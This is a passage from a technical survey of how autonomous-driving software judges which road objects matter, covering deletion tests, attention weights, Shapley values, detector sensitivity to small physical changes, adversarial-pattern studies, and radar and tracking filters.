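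When Philion and colleagues deleted each object in a scene in turn, the highest-scoring objects were ones that people would also consider important, though not always the nearest. They also showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked in opposite order of danger. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the error that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some respondents' comments showed they had misunderstood the task, and the comparison involved only one rival score. The result therefore supports PKL as the better of the two, but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

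PKL is awkward for judging relevance because it ignores distance, so moving probability into the next square can count as much as moving it into a square 20 m away. It also has no natural threshold, and its values depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner. The planner's mistakes affect the scores too. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) describes a scene in which deletion gave vehicles the wrong importance because the driving software had mispredicted the ego vehicle's trajectory.

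### A threshold set by noise

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measure the effect of a deletion in metres and metres per second, and set the threshold by experiment. They simulated more than 80,000 scenes on single-lane and multi-lane roads, with PlanT 2.0 driving the ego vehicle. This planner receives a map, the speed limit, the route, and the position, heading and class of each object. From its output come a planned speed and a path of 20 points, one metre apart. For each object $o$, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez deleted the object, ran the planner again and calculated

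$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}} - v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\; \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{ref}}$ and $v_o$ are the planned speeds with and without the object, and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the displacement error between the two planned paths. The object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Taking the larger of the two ratios is important because the same slow car can cause either reaction. On a single-lane road the ego vehicle has to slow down behind it, while on a wider road it may change lane at almost the same speed.

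The two divisors are the noise floors. PlanT 2.0 receives its objects in a numbered sequence, and the numbering slightly affects its calculations, so the planned speed and path can change when the same objects arrive in a different order. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile.

This is an instability as defined at the start. In about one comparison in a hundred, the planned speed changed by more than 2 m/s (7 km/h) although nothing in the street had moved. Deleting an object may produce some of the same noise if the objects after it move up a place in the sequence.

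The floors also hide real effects. If a pedestrian at the kerb makes the planner choose 8.5 m/s instead of 10, $R_o$ is 0.75 and the pedestrian counts as irrelevant. But with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², that reduction shortens the stopping distance from 22.5 m to 17.5 m. If the planner moves over by one metre to give a cyclist more room, the cyclist scores at most 0.67. Three objects that each lower the speed by 1.5 m/s may together lower it by 4.5 m/s, even though each counts as irrelevant. A score below 1 therefore means only that the test could not distinguish the object's effect from noise.

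False alarms are rarer. Deleting an object with no effect would produce a change above at least one of the two floors 1% to 2% of the time, if deleting produces as much noise as reordering. In a scene with 20 such objects, that is 0.2 to 0.4 false alarms on average. Averaging the planner's output over many random orders, before and after the deletion, would lower the noise and reveal weaker effects, but each additional order requires another run of the planner.

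### Attention weights as a shortcut

Deletion requires a new plan for every object, so researchers have looked for a method that needs less computation. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, a neural network that uses attention weights to determine how strongly each input feeds into each output. The network calculates these weights anyway, and one might expect an object with a large weight to have a large effect.

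Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested this idea against their deletion scores. They combined the weights in three ways: using only the last layer, adding them up over the whole network, and multiplying them from layer to layer to trace how information spreads. They then ranked the objects and counted those above the first sharp drop in the ranking as relevant. Adding up the weights found the most relevant objects.

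| Road | Relevant objects found, if the scene has one | Relevant objects found, if it has two | Selected objects that are relevant, if the method selects one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The table overstates the method's performance. The first two columns of results use a lenient definition of a sharp drop and the last column uses a strict one, so no single setting achieves all these figures.

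The 98.3% arises because attention tends to be greatest for the object directly ahead, and on a straight single-lane road only that object is likely to affect the plan. The same tendency explains why barely a quarter of the selected objects there were relevant, since a car ahead that drives fast enough gives the planner no reason to slow down. The tendency may come from PlanT 2.0's training, in which it learned to imitate a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the object ahead.

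When a scene has two relevant objects, the method finds about one of them on average. In one scene, two slow cars blocked both lanes, but the method selected only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. At an intersection, it selected a car that was already leaving and missed one that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

*Importance is in your attention* (2022) had reached a more favourable conclusion. It reports a strong positive correlation between the attention a road user receives and the change in the ego vehicle's predicted trajectory when that road user is deleted. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models, and because a correlation across many objects can be high even if the method often picks the wrong object in individual scenes.

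Some of the poor precision may also come from the reference. An object whose effect is just below the noise floor counts as irrelevant, so selecting it counts as a false alarm. The same happens when deleting an object doesn't change the plan because a second object has the same effect. Attention's precision may therefore be somewhat higher than the table suggests, though nobody has measured by how much. The missed objects still count as errors, because deleting each of them did change the plan.

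### Testing a filter on a whole dataset

Storms and colleagues checked their urban criteria by deleting the excluded objects and using a motion-prediction network as a proxy for human drivers. If the network's predictions are just as accurate without those objects, the drivers were probably not reacting to them.

The network's output varies even when its input does not. With identical input, predictions differed from run to run by 0.33 m on average, which is a third of the average prediction error of 0.96 m. Storms and colleagues therefore ran the network ten times on each version of the nuScenes test scenes and compared the distributions of the errors. They used the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures the gap between two cumulative distributions. For two sets of $n$ errors it calculates

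$$T = \frac{n}{2}\int \bigl(F(e) - G(e)\bigr)^2\, dH(e)$$

where $F(e)$ and $G(e)$ are the shares of errors no larger than $e$ in each set, and $H$ is the distribution of both sets combined. A large $T$ corresponds to a small p-value, meaning that a gap of this size would rarely arise by chance.

Storms and colleagues constructed two bad criteria to check whether the test would detect them. One deleted every object, and the other deleted only vehicles within 2 m of the line straight ahead of the ego vehicle, about 5% of all objects. The test detected both, with average p-values below 0.005. The real criteria exclude 10% of the objects, yet their p-values were similar to those between runs with identical input. This indicates that the test responds to which objects are missing and not simply to how many.

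But individual predictions can change even when the distribution of errors does not. Suppose deletion increases the error from 0.5 m to 1.5 m in one scene and reduces it from 1.5 m to 0.5 m in another. The set of errors is the same before and after deletion, although the prediction changed considerably in both scenes. Even within one scene, a prediction can move from one metre left of the true path to one metre right of it without changing the error.

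The test can also miss rare failures. If deletion alters $k$ of $n$ errors, $F$ and $G$ differ by at most $k/n$, so $T$ is at most $k^2/(2n)$. With 10,000 scenes, 95 errors could change by any amount and $T$ would still be at most 0.45, just below the 0.46 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The test can therefore support a filter's general validity, but it can't rule out that the filter removes the one relevant pedestrian in a few scenes.

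Storms and colleagues look only at results over the whole dataset. They argue that the result in a single scene means little, because the recording shows only one of the many ways the driver could have moved, so a bad prediction can't be distinguished from an unlucky one. They add that this rules out single-scene measures such as PKL for networks with random output. The argument is convincing for accuracy, but less so for the change that a deletion causes, which a tester can estimate by repeating the runs. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging ten runs reduces it from 0.33 m to about 0.10 m.

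### Deleting objects from camera images

Repeated runs don't always produce a stable result. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo 1, an Nvidia model that turns camera images into a trajectory. The model has no object list to edit, so they used an image generator to replace each object, one at a time, with plausible background in 210 nuScenes scenes. They ranked the objects in each scene by how far removing each one moved the average of several predicted trajectories.

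Across three runs with different random seeds, 5.7% of the objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. Random rankings of 15 objects, roughly the average number per scene, would give about 0.4% and 4%. The rankings contain some information, but not enough to tell which object in a given scene mattered most. Panda and colleagues had also blanked out the other cameras and given the model one still image instead of a sequence. This unfamiliar input may have made the results less stable.

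The size of an effect is also hard to interpret for such models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports the effect of removing an object relative to the effect of blanking the camera image. A 0.4 m shift from removing an object is large if blanking the image moves the trajectory only 0.5 m, and small if blanking moves it 10 m. This scale complements a noise floor, which sets the smallest effect the test can detect.

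Panda and colleagues suggest another reason for the unstable rankings. A person on a crossing and two red lights all indicate that the vehicle should stop, so removing one leaves the others in place. This problem would remain even if the planner had no noise.

### When two objects have the same effect

In the earlier example of two pedestrians who block the road, suppose the planned speed is 0 m/s if either or both are present and 8 m/s if neither is. Deleting only one leaves the speed at 0, so each pedestrian scores 0. A filter that discarded every object with a score below 1 would discard both, and the planner would then choose 8 m/s.

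If the second pedestrian walks away, deleting the first raises the planned speed from 0 to 8 m/s, so the first pedestrian's score rises from 0 to 4. She has not moved, and the vehicle remains stationary. Removal-based relevance can therefore flip because of a change elsewhere in the scene, even when the planner's decision is stable. The geometric tests that consider one object at a time avoid this weakness because each pedestrian would fail them regardless of the other.

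*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes the same problem at a T-junction, where the ego vehicle has to give way to two approaching cars. To solve it, the method starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time. Either car alone makes the ego vehicle wait, so both are relevant.

Testing each object alone on the road works when one object is enough to change the plan, but fails when the effect requires two. For example, if two slow cars block both lanes, testing either one alone leaves the ego vehicle a free lane where it can keep its speed, so neither car appears to slow it down. Deleting either car from the full scene also frees a lane, and the resulting change in the plan correctly shows that the car matters.

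### Groups and Shapley values

One fix is to delete objects in groups. Deleting both pedestrians changes the plan, which shows that at least one of them matters. Deleting a harmless bystander along with them would also change it, so only the smallest groups that change the plan are informative. The number of objects in such a group is a margin in the sense defined earlier. It is two for the pedestrians and one for the slow cars.

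The other repair is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Imagine the objects entering an empty scene one after another in a random order. An object's Shapley value is the average change that its arrival causes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ objects, $S$ is a group that does not contain object $i$, and $v(S)$ is the effect on the plan when only that group is present. For the pedestrians, $v$ is 1 if the vehicle has to stop and 0 otherwise. The pedestrian added first contributes 1 and the other 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of one half.

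| Measure | Pedestrians, either of whom stops the vehicle | Slow cars, which slow the vehicle only together |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one from the full scene | 0 each | 1 each |
| Add one to an empty scene | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Smallest group whose deletion changes the plan | 2 objects | 1 object |

The Shapley value identifies every relevant road user in both scenes, but its result is the same for both even though one scene is more stable. The vehicle still has to stop if one pedestrian leaves, but it no longer has to slow down if one of the cars leaves.

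Dividing the effect also causes problems with crowds. If five pedestrians block the road and any one of them alone would stop the vehicle, each receives a fifth of the 8 m/s, or 1.6 m/s. This is below the noise floor of 2.0 m/s, so with an unchanged threshold all five would count as irrelevant again.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which brings 26 methods for explaining models into one framework, says the Shapley value gives the most complete summary of how a model works but is considerably slower to compute than simpler methods. The computing time rises steeply with the number of objects. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo report that Autoware, an open-source driving system, needs about 160 ms to calculate a new trajectory and that a vehicle may detect up to 30 objects. If run one after another, the calculations would take the following times.

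| What the tester evaluates, with 30 objects | New plans | Time at 160 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Every single object | 30 | 4.8 seconds |
| Every pair | 435 | 70 seconds |
| Every group of three | 4,060 | 11 minutes |
| Every possible group (exact Shapley values) | 1.07 billion | 5.4 years |

Sampling makes Shapley values fast enough to compute in tests, though not while driving. A hundred random orders require about 3,000 plans, which take eight minutes, and would estimate each pedestrian's value of one half with a standard error of 0.05. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, use the Shapley formula to measure how much each road user improves or worsens a trajectory prediction. They describe sampling as a way to reduce the computation, but still limited part of their analysis to scenes with at most 24 road users.

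Jost and colleagues also found that such scores depend closely on the particular trained model. Repeated runs of the same model mostly identified the same road users as helpful. But when they trained the same design five times from different random starting points, the five models' results differed almost as much as random guesses would. If planners behave the same way, retraining one could change its list of relevant objects even if the street and the training data stayed the same.

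Removing an object and watching the plan cannot, on its own, show whether the planner was reacting soundly to the object or relying on it spuriously. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of removing the object with a separate estimate of whether the object could physically affect the decision, calculated from its position, speed and class.

### Deleting an object and moving it

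Removing an object is a large change, and a small change can affect the plan differently. A parked car with 60 cm of clearance may score 0 because removing it leaves the plan the same, even though moving it 15 cm towards the lane would change the plan. The score therefore applies only to the current scene and does not measure how far the car is from becoming relevant.

Placing objects in many positions comes closer to answering that question. Philion and colleagues inserted a false object one metre square at each point of a grid and calculated the PKL for each position. The most dangerous positions lay mostly along the ego vehicle's likely path. Lusvarghi and colleagues produced a similar map with 2 by 2 m cells, using a small model trained to estimate the effect of adding an object. The model takes 0.9 ms per object instead of 160 ms, so the map can be updated about once a second. The distance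 from a parked car to the nearest cell where it would matter is a rough estimate of its margin, although the cells are too large to show a shift of 15 cm.

The faster model's judgements can also flip, because it sorts each object's heading into four 90-degree sectors. Turning a car from 44 to 46 degrees changes the model's input, while turning it from 46 to 134 degrees does not. The model also relies on a prediction of where the object will go. In one example, a car about to turn across the junction displaced the ego vehicle's planned trajectory by 6.1 m on average, while a car that was going to stop and give way had no effect.

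Lusvarghi and colleagues consider this more accurate than human labels, which mark such a waiting car as important. But their simulation supplied the car's actual future movement, which a real vehicle has to predict.

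## Small changes that alter what the sensors and detectors report

The distance formulas and the deletion tests both start from an object list and assume that moving a parked car changes only that car's entry. A real vehicle has to produce the list from sensor data, and this assumption then often fails. Turning a car can change the class the detector gives it. Adding an object can make a different one disappear from the list, even if the new object hides nothing. The planner may then be given a wrong list, even if it works correctly itself.

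### Why neighbouring objects affect each other

Most detectors are neural networks that process an image in layers. Each layer calculates its values from small windows of the layer below, so the later values depend on larger and larger areas of the image. The area that influences one value is its receptive field. If layer $l$ uses windows $k_l$ wide and moves them $t_l$ positions at a time, the receptive field after the last layer has a width of

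$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} t_i$$

In a convolutional network with five layers, each with windows 3 values wide and steps of 2, each output value depends on a patch of the image 63 pixels wide. Real detectors have many more layers. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 20 m away is about 30 pixels wide, so the values that lead to the label "pedestrian" also depend on whatever stands to either side of the person.

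Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, used a single image to trace how pixels that are not part of an object can affect its label. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

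A network learns from its training images which things tend to appear together. This often helps it recognise an object, especially one that is small or half hidden, but it can also mislead the network. In one image, a network labelled the foot of a cow next to a television as a "remote".

Objects can also interfere with each other's detection after the network has finished. Many detectors propose several boxes for the same object, then remove duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting any box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeating with the remaining boxes. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two boxes of the same size, level with each other, with width $w$ and a sideways offset $d$, it is $(w-d)/(w+d)$.

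Suppose two pedestrians stand 20 m away, one partly behind the other, and the detector allows boxes to overlap by up to 0.5. If the pedestrians' centres are 22 cm apart sideways, or 11 pixels in the image, their boxes overlap by 0.46 and the detector keeps both. If one pedestrian steps 4 cm towards the other, the overlap rises to 0.54 and the detector deletes the box with the lower score. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such effects can spread across an image. If a new object partly hides an old one and the old object's box disappears, a box that it had suppressed can return and suppress another.

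Small physical changes can also affect lidar detectors, because they usually group laser points before looking for objects. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how Baidu's driving system, Apollo, does this. Apollo uses a detailed map to remove points outside the road, sorts the remaining points within 60 m into a grid of 512 × 512 cells, and calculates features for each cell, such as the number of points in it. If the grid reaches 60 m in every direction, each cell is about 23 cm wide. Moving a car by 5 cm can shift the points along its side into the next row of cells, which changes the input for both rows.

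### Turning a familiar object

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how well an image classifier recognises rotated objects. They rendered 30 computer models of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background and gave the pictures to Google's Inception-v3. The classifier labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when they showed ordinary views, but in random positions and orientations it was right only 3% of the time for the median object. Many of these poses, such as a bus lying on its roof, are rare on real roads, so the 3% is a poor estimate of accuracy in everyday driving.

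Another of their experiments comes closer to testing small physical changes. For each object, they took 100 poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, set one property at a time to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error.

| What changed | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Turning about the vertical axis | 10.3° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 8.0° |
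| Rolling to one side | 9.2° |
| Position in the picture, sideways | 2 pixels |
| Position in the picture, up or down | 4.5 pixels |
| Size in the picture | 5.4% of the box's area |

For an object 20 m away, the change in size corresponds to moving it about half a metre nearer or farther.

The true margins could be smaller than those in the table. With 100 random angles spread over a full circle, the nearest one lies almost 2° from the starting pose on average, so the search would have missed many smaller rotations. But the starting poses came from the random sample and were often unusual, so a car in an ordinary side view may tolerate more rotation than the table shows.

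Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. They gave it the poses that Inception-v3, a classifier, had confidently mislabelled, limited to the 13 objects both networks had been trained to recognise. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of these poses wrong too. Retraining helped mainly with the objects used in the training. After AlexNet, an older network, had trained on random poses of the 30 object models, its error rate on those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89% on seven new ones.

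When a label is wrong, the planner may still receive a bounding box in the right place. The error matters when later steps depend on the class, as in Tempe, where the software used the class to predict where the woman would go.

### Adding an object elsewhere in the picture

In "The Elephant in the Room", Rosenfeld and colleagues cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others. In one example, they placed an elephant at different positions in a picture of a living room. The object detector, one of the strongest at the time, missed the elephant in many positions and once labelled it a chair. In some positions, the detector also missed a cup or a book that the elephant did not touch, and labelled a chair as a couch.

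One study tested how often pasting an object into an image changes the boxes a detector draws around the other objects. It moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. For each position, it paired the original boxes with the new ones and averaged their overlap, counting a missing box as zero. When the pasted object covered none of the original boxes, the average fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of positions.

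That figure leaves out many lost objects. If one of four objects in an image disappears while the others stay exactly the same, the score is still 0.75. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the loss of a single object would count in any image with fewer than 20 objects, and the share of affected positions rises to 9%. But this limit also counts boxes that have only shifted a little, so for images with fewer than 20 objects, the share of positions in which an object vanished is at most 9%, and probably lower.

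Pasting creates hard edges and odd combinations that a camera would never record, which may account for some of the errors. Unfamiliar combinations don't explain all of them, because Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same picture. The percentages don't apply to driving, because the detectors are now old and the scenes were living rooms rather than streets. But the experiment does show that a detector can stop detecting an object that is still in full view because something elsewhere in the picture has changed.

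### Laser points that should not matter

Zhou and Sun (2019) looked for the same effect in Apollo's lidar software. They took 1,000 recorded frames for each test, scattered random points in the space outside the road area, and compared the detected obstacles with and without the extra points. In reality such points could come from sensor noise, airborne particles or an insect. Apollo's map filter should discard them, so the number of obstacles on the road should never fall. (This rule is a metamorphic relation, and checking it requires no labelled obstacles.)

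| Points added to a frame, which normally had over 100,000 | Frames in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

Ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear in one frame, and 1,000 extra points removed three cars in another. The true rates may be higher, because counting obstacles misses cases where one disappears and a false one appears. Variation between identical runs cannot explain the pattern, since it would affect all three rows about equally.

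Baidu's engineers confirmed the error and suggested training the network on more varied data. The test left out Apollo's tracker, which combines successive frames, so the planner might still have received an obstacle that was missing from one frame. The percentages apply only to the early version of Apollo. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a later lidar detector with a different design and an added module for partly hidden objects.

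Smaller disturbances can affect more recent detectors too. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tested five lidar detectors, including one from Apollo. In the worst case, moving laser points by less than 2 cm changed the number of detected obstacles by 17.5%. These movements were smaller than the 3 to 5 cm accuracy that manufacturers state for two common sensors.

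Pham and colleagues wanted to imitate sensor errors, but some of their changes resemble physical ones. In one test they shifted points on an obstacle by 2 cm in the same direction, which is roughly what the sensor would record if the obstacle had moved 2 cm. In another they removed 60% of an obstacle's points to imitate repainting it from white to black.

These results mean that if a car disappears from the detector's list after someone moves it 2 cm, the sensor's own error may be the cause. To find out, the tester has to scan both arrangements several times and compare how often the car goes missing in each.

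### A partly hidden stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five newer detectors in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and varied the weather, the position of the sun and the objects near the sign. The first set of simulations covered 972 combinations of these conditions and the second covered 1,056. The detectors that examined the camera images were YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and three versions of DETR, a design that needs no separate step to remove duplicate boxes.

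The safety criterion was that the five detectors' average probability for "stop sign" should reach 0.75 before the car was too close to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. The study set this distance at 25.55 m for a dry road.

The detectors easily met the criterion in many combinations. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions, and objects that partly hid the sign delayed its detection. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in clear weather, the average probability was almost zero at 25.55 m and did not pass 0.75 until the car was less than 13.55 m away. With a reaction time of one second, the car would travel 13.4 m before it began to brake, so it would reach the sign at nearly full speed.

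The sign requires a stop whether or not the ambulance is there, so the correct judgement does not change. The result therefore clearly fails the first demand of stability, and an ordinary parked vehicle is enough to cause the failure.

The study understates the danger in the rainy scenes because it uses the dry-road stopping distance for them too. With Vassilev and colleagues' value for wet asphalt, $f = 0.25$, the formula gives about 51 m at the same speed. Requiring an average of 0.75 across the five detectors is strict and may overstate the danger, because if one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94. A moderately low average may therefore mean only that one detector has failed, but an average near zero means that all five have.

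Detection did not always improve as the car approached the sign. In a run with a real car at 10 mph, a person standing in front of the sign hid part of it. The average passed 0.75 at about 28 m, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. In a second run at 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m. Agreement between several detectors is therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly when they were all trained on the same images, as these were.

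These two runs are the study's only real-world tests, and the detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving data. A production vehicle might also have the sign on its map. The study shows that partly hiding a sign can still make detectors several generations newer than YOLOv3 fail. It doesn't show whether newer detectors have overcome the faults found in 2018, because it did not rotate the sign or test the effect of an object elsewhere in the picture. One of the added objects, a fire engine, stood behind the sign as camouflage, which tests the effect of a confusing background.

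### When the model's stated reason changes

Some planners that work directly from camera images also produce a sentence explaining the plan. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such planner, Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They altered the images rather than the physical scene, using eight changes: four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening, and light and heavy artificial fog.

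In 5,443 of the 15,968 altered samples, the model's explanation changed. The planned path then deviated from the original one by 21.82 m on average, compared with 4.13 m when the explanation stayed the same. These figures sound like distances on the road, but they appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path into one number:

$$L = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert p_t - q_t \rVert^2}$$

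Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the positions at point $t$ before and after the change. If every point moves by the same distance, $L$ is eight times that distance. On this reading, 21.82 m corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 m per point, and 4.13 m to about 0.5 m. The study's 5 m limit for an unsafe deviation would be only about 0.6 m per point.

A shift of 2.7 m is still most of a lane's width. The average error against the recorded vehicle's path rose much less, from 2.00 m to 2.30 m under the heaviest noise. As in the deletion tests, a path can change considerably without its error growing.

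In some of the changed explanations, the model reversed its judgement of whether an object was relevant. In one example, it first kept its distance because of a vehicle directly ahead, then planned to continue in its lane because no road user needed attention, although the vehicle was still there. Nearly all the changes involved a different action or object, not just new wording.

Even the lightest noise, which imitates that of an ordinary camera sensor, changed 18% of the explanations. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the model's words are sampled partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the input can still change the first word and then the rest of the sentence. Running the unaltered images with other seeds would show how often the explanations change by chance alone.

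A changed explanation could serve as a warning, since it accompanied 65% of the deviations above the 5 m limit and 10% of those below it. But detecting the change requires an unaltered image for comparison, which a vehicle driving in fog doesn't have. The study also doesn't show that the explanation controls the path, since both may depend on the same damaged visual information.

### From a detection error to a dangerous plan

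The changes described so far were random or chosen by hand. An adversarial object has a shape, surface or position that someone has optimised to cause an error. Researchers have used such objects to make detectors overlook a vehicle or mistake a small roadside item for one. These tests can prove that a harmful arrangement exists, but they cannot show how often one would arise by accident.

Attacks are also useful for studying how detection errors affect driving. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues connected two camera-based detectors to a path planner and tested them on 600 recorded scenes. The planner had to reach a point 15 m away, in the same lane or a neighbouring one. Their safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path.

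One kind of attack made faint changes to every pixel, and the other placed a small printed pattern in the image. The table compares their results for staying in lane.

| Detector and input | Detection precision, easy objects | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, unaltered images | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, faint changes to every pixel | almost 0% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN, unaltered images | 56.5% | 95.3% |
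| Stereo R-CNN, pattern in the direction of travel | 47.8% | 54.7% |

A larger loss of precision therefore did not mean a larger loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the errors occurred. The faint pixel changes tended to produce ghost objects at the roadside, which greatly lowered the precision score but left the vehicle's path clear. The printed pattern produced fewer errors, but they were in the vehicle's intended path. When the pattern was elsewhere in the image, the safe driving rate stayed close to normal.

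The strictness of the precision score probably also contributes. The score counts a detected box as correct only if its overlap with the true box exceeds 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long, a box of the right size that is 80 cm too far forward fails this test, even though a planner would still avoid the car.

In most of the additional failures behind the fall to 54.7%, the planner found no path. Collisions rose from about 1% to 3% of all scenes. A vehicle without a path may stop, which is usually less harmful than a collision, though an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can cause one.

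The experiment plans only one short path from each scene, so it can't show what happens when a detection comes and goes. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulation in which this happened. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned accordingly, then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path that ignored them. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision. In another simulation, it stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. The study found that bad outcomes usually resulted from several failures in a row rather than a single failure.

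Physical changes are more likely than random noise to cause a long series of misses. If noise hides a pedestrian in 3% of frames, independently each time, three misses in a row occur about once in 37,000 sets of three frames. But a parked vehicle blocking the view is still there in the next frame, and the view past it changes only gradually. In the simulation with the ambulance, the average probability for the stop sign remained too low over the 12 m between the stopping distance and the point of reliable detection. A car travelling at 30 mph with a camera taking ten pictures a second would record about nine frames over that distance.

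## Filters that drop objects by class, motion or track history

A vehicle's object detectors output more than its planner can use, including reflections, duplicates and objects that don't exist. Software between the detectors and the planner therefore discards some detections and gives others little weight, which keeps the vehicle from braking for a bridge or a plastic bag. But each of these filters relies on some property of the object, such as its speed, class or time in view, and a small change in the scene can make the filter discard a real hazard or give it too little weight.

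### Radar returns from things that stand still

A radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking. If the ego vehicle drives at speed $v$ and an object stands still at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the distance shrinks at $v\cos\theta$. Software can therefore class an object as stationary if its measured closing speed $u$ satisfies

$$|u - v\cos\theta| < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for measurement error. Signs, guard rails and drain covers all meet this condition and can reflect radar strongly. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly. A sign gantry 100 m ahead and 5 m above the sensor is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal, so the radar may place it in the vehicle's lane. Some driver-assistance systems avoid such false alarms by ignoring stationary returns unless a camera confirms them.

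The condition tests only for movement along the line of sight. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and a pedestrian is 28.6 m ahead, 4 m from the edge of its path and 5 m from the centre. She walks straight towards the path at 1.4 m/s. Only 0.24 m/s of this is movement towards the sensor, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ m/s the filter treats her as stationary. If both keep going, it does so until the vehicle is about 4 m from the point where she enters its path. Had she turned 11 degrees towards the vehicle at the start, she would have crossed the threshold immediately. (A real pedestrian's swinging arms and legs produce a spread of speeds, which some radars use to recognise people.)

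Some systems that drop stationary objects keep those they have already tracked in motion. They keep a car that brakes to a halt in view but drop one that was already parked when it came into range. Two scenes with identical layouts can therefore produce different judgements, and a tester who only rearranges objects in a still scene will miss this.

Not all systems suppress stationary returns. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at speed differences of up to 31 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software switched that system off whenever it was driving the car.

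### Confidence cut-offs and confirmation

A detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and software usually drops those below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the object completely. To stop objects from flickering in and out, a tracker may accept a new one only after the detector has reported it in at least $m$ of the last $n$ frames. If the detector reports it in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, the chance of acceptance is

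$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table compares two such rules.

| What the detector reports | Accepted if seen in 3 of 5 frames | Accepted if seen in 2 of 5 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Real object, in 60% of frames | 68% | 91% |
| Real object, in 40% of frames | 32% | 66% |
| Ghost, in 5% of frames | 0.12% | 2.3% |

If a change, such as a sign hiding the pedestrian's legs, lowers her detection rate from 60% to 40%, the stricter rule is half as likely to accept her. The weaker rule accepts her more often but also accepts about 19 times as many ghosts. Waiting for more frames helps less than the formula predicts, because physical obstructions usually cause misses in consecutive frames.

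### When a new label erases the speed

Software that predicts movement needs several frames for another reason. If each measured position has a random error of $\sigma$ and the frames are $\Delta t$ apart, fitting a straight line to $N$ positions gives a speed with an error of

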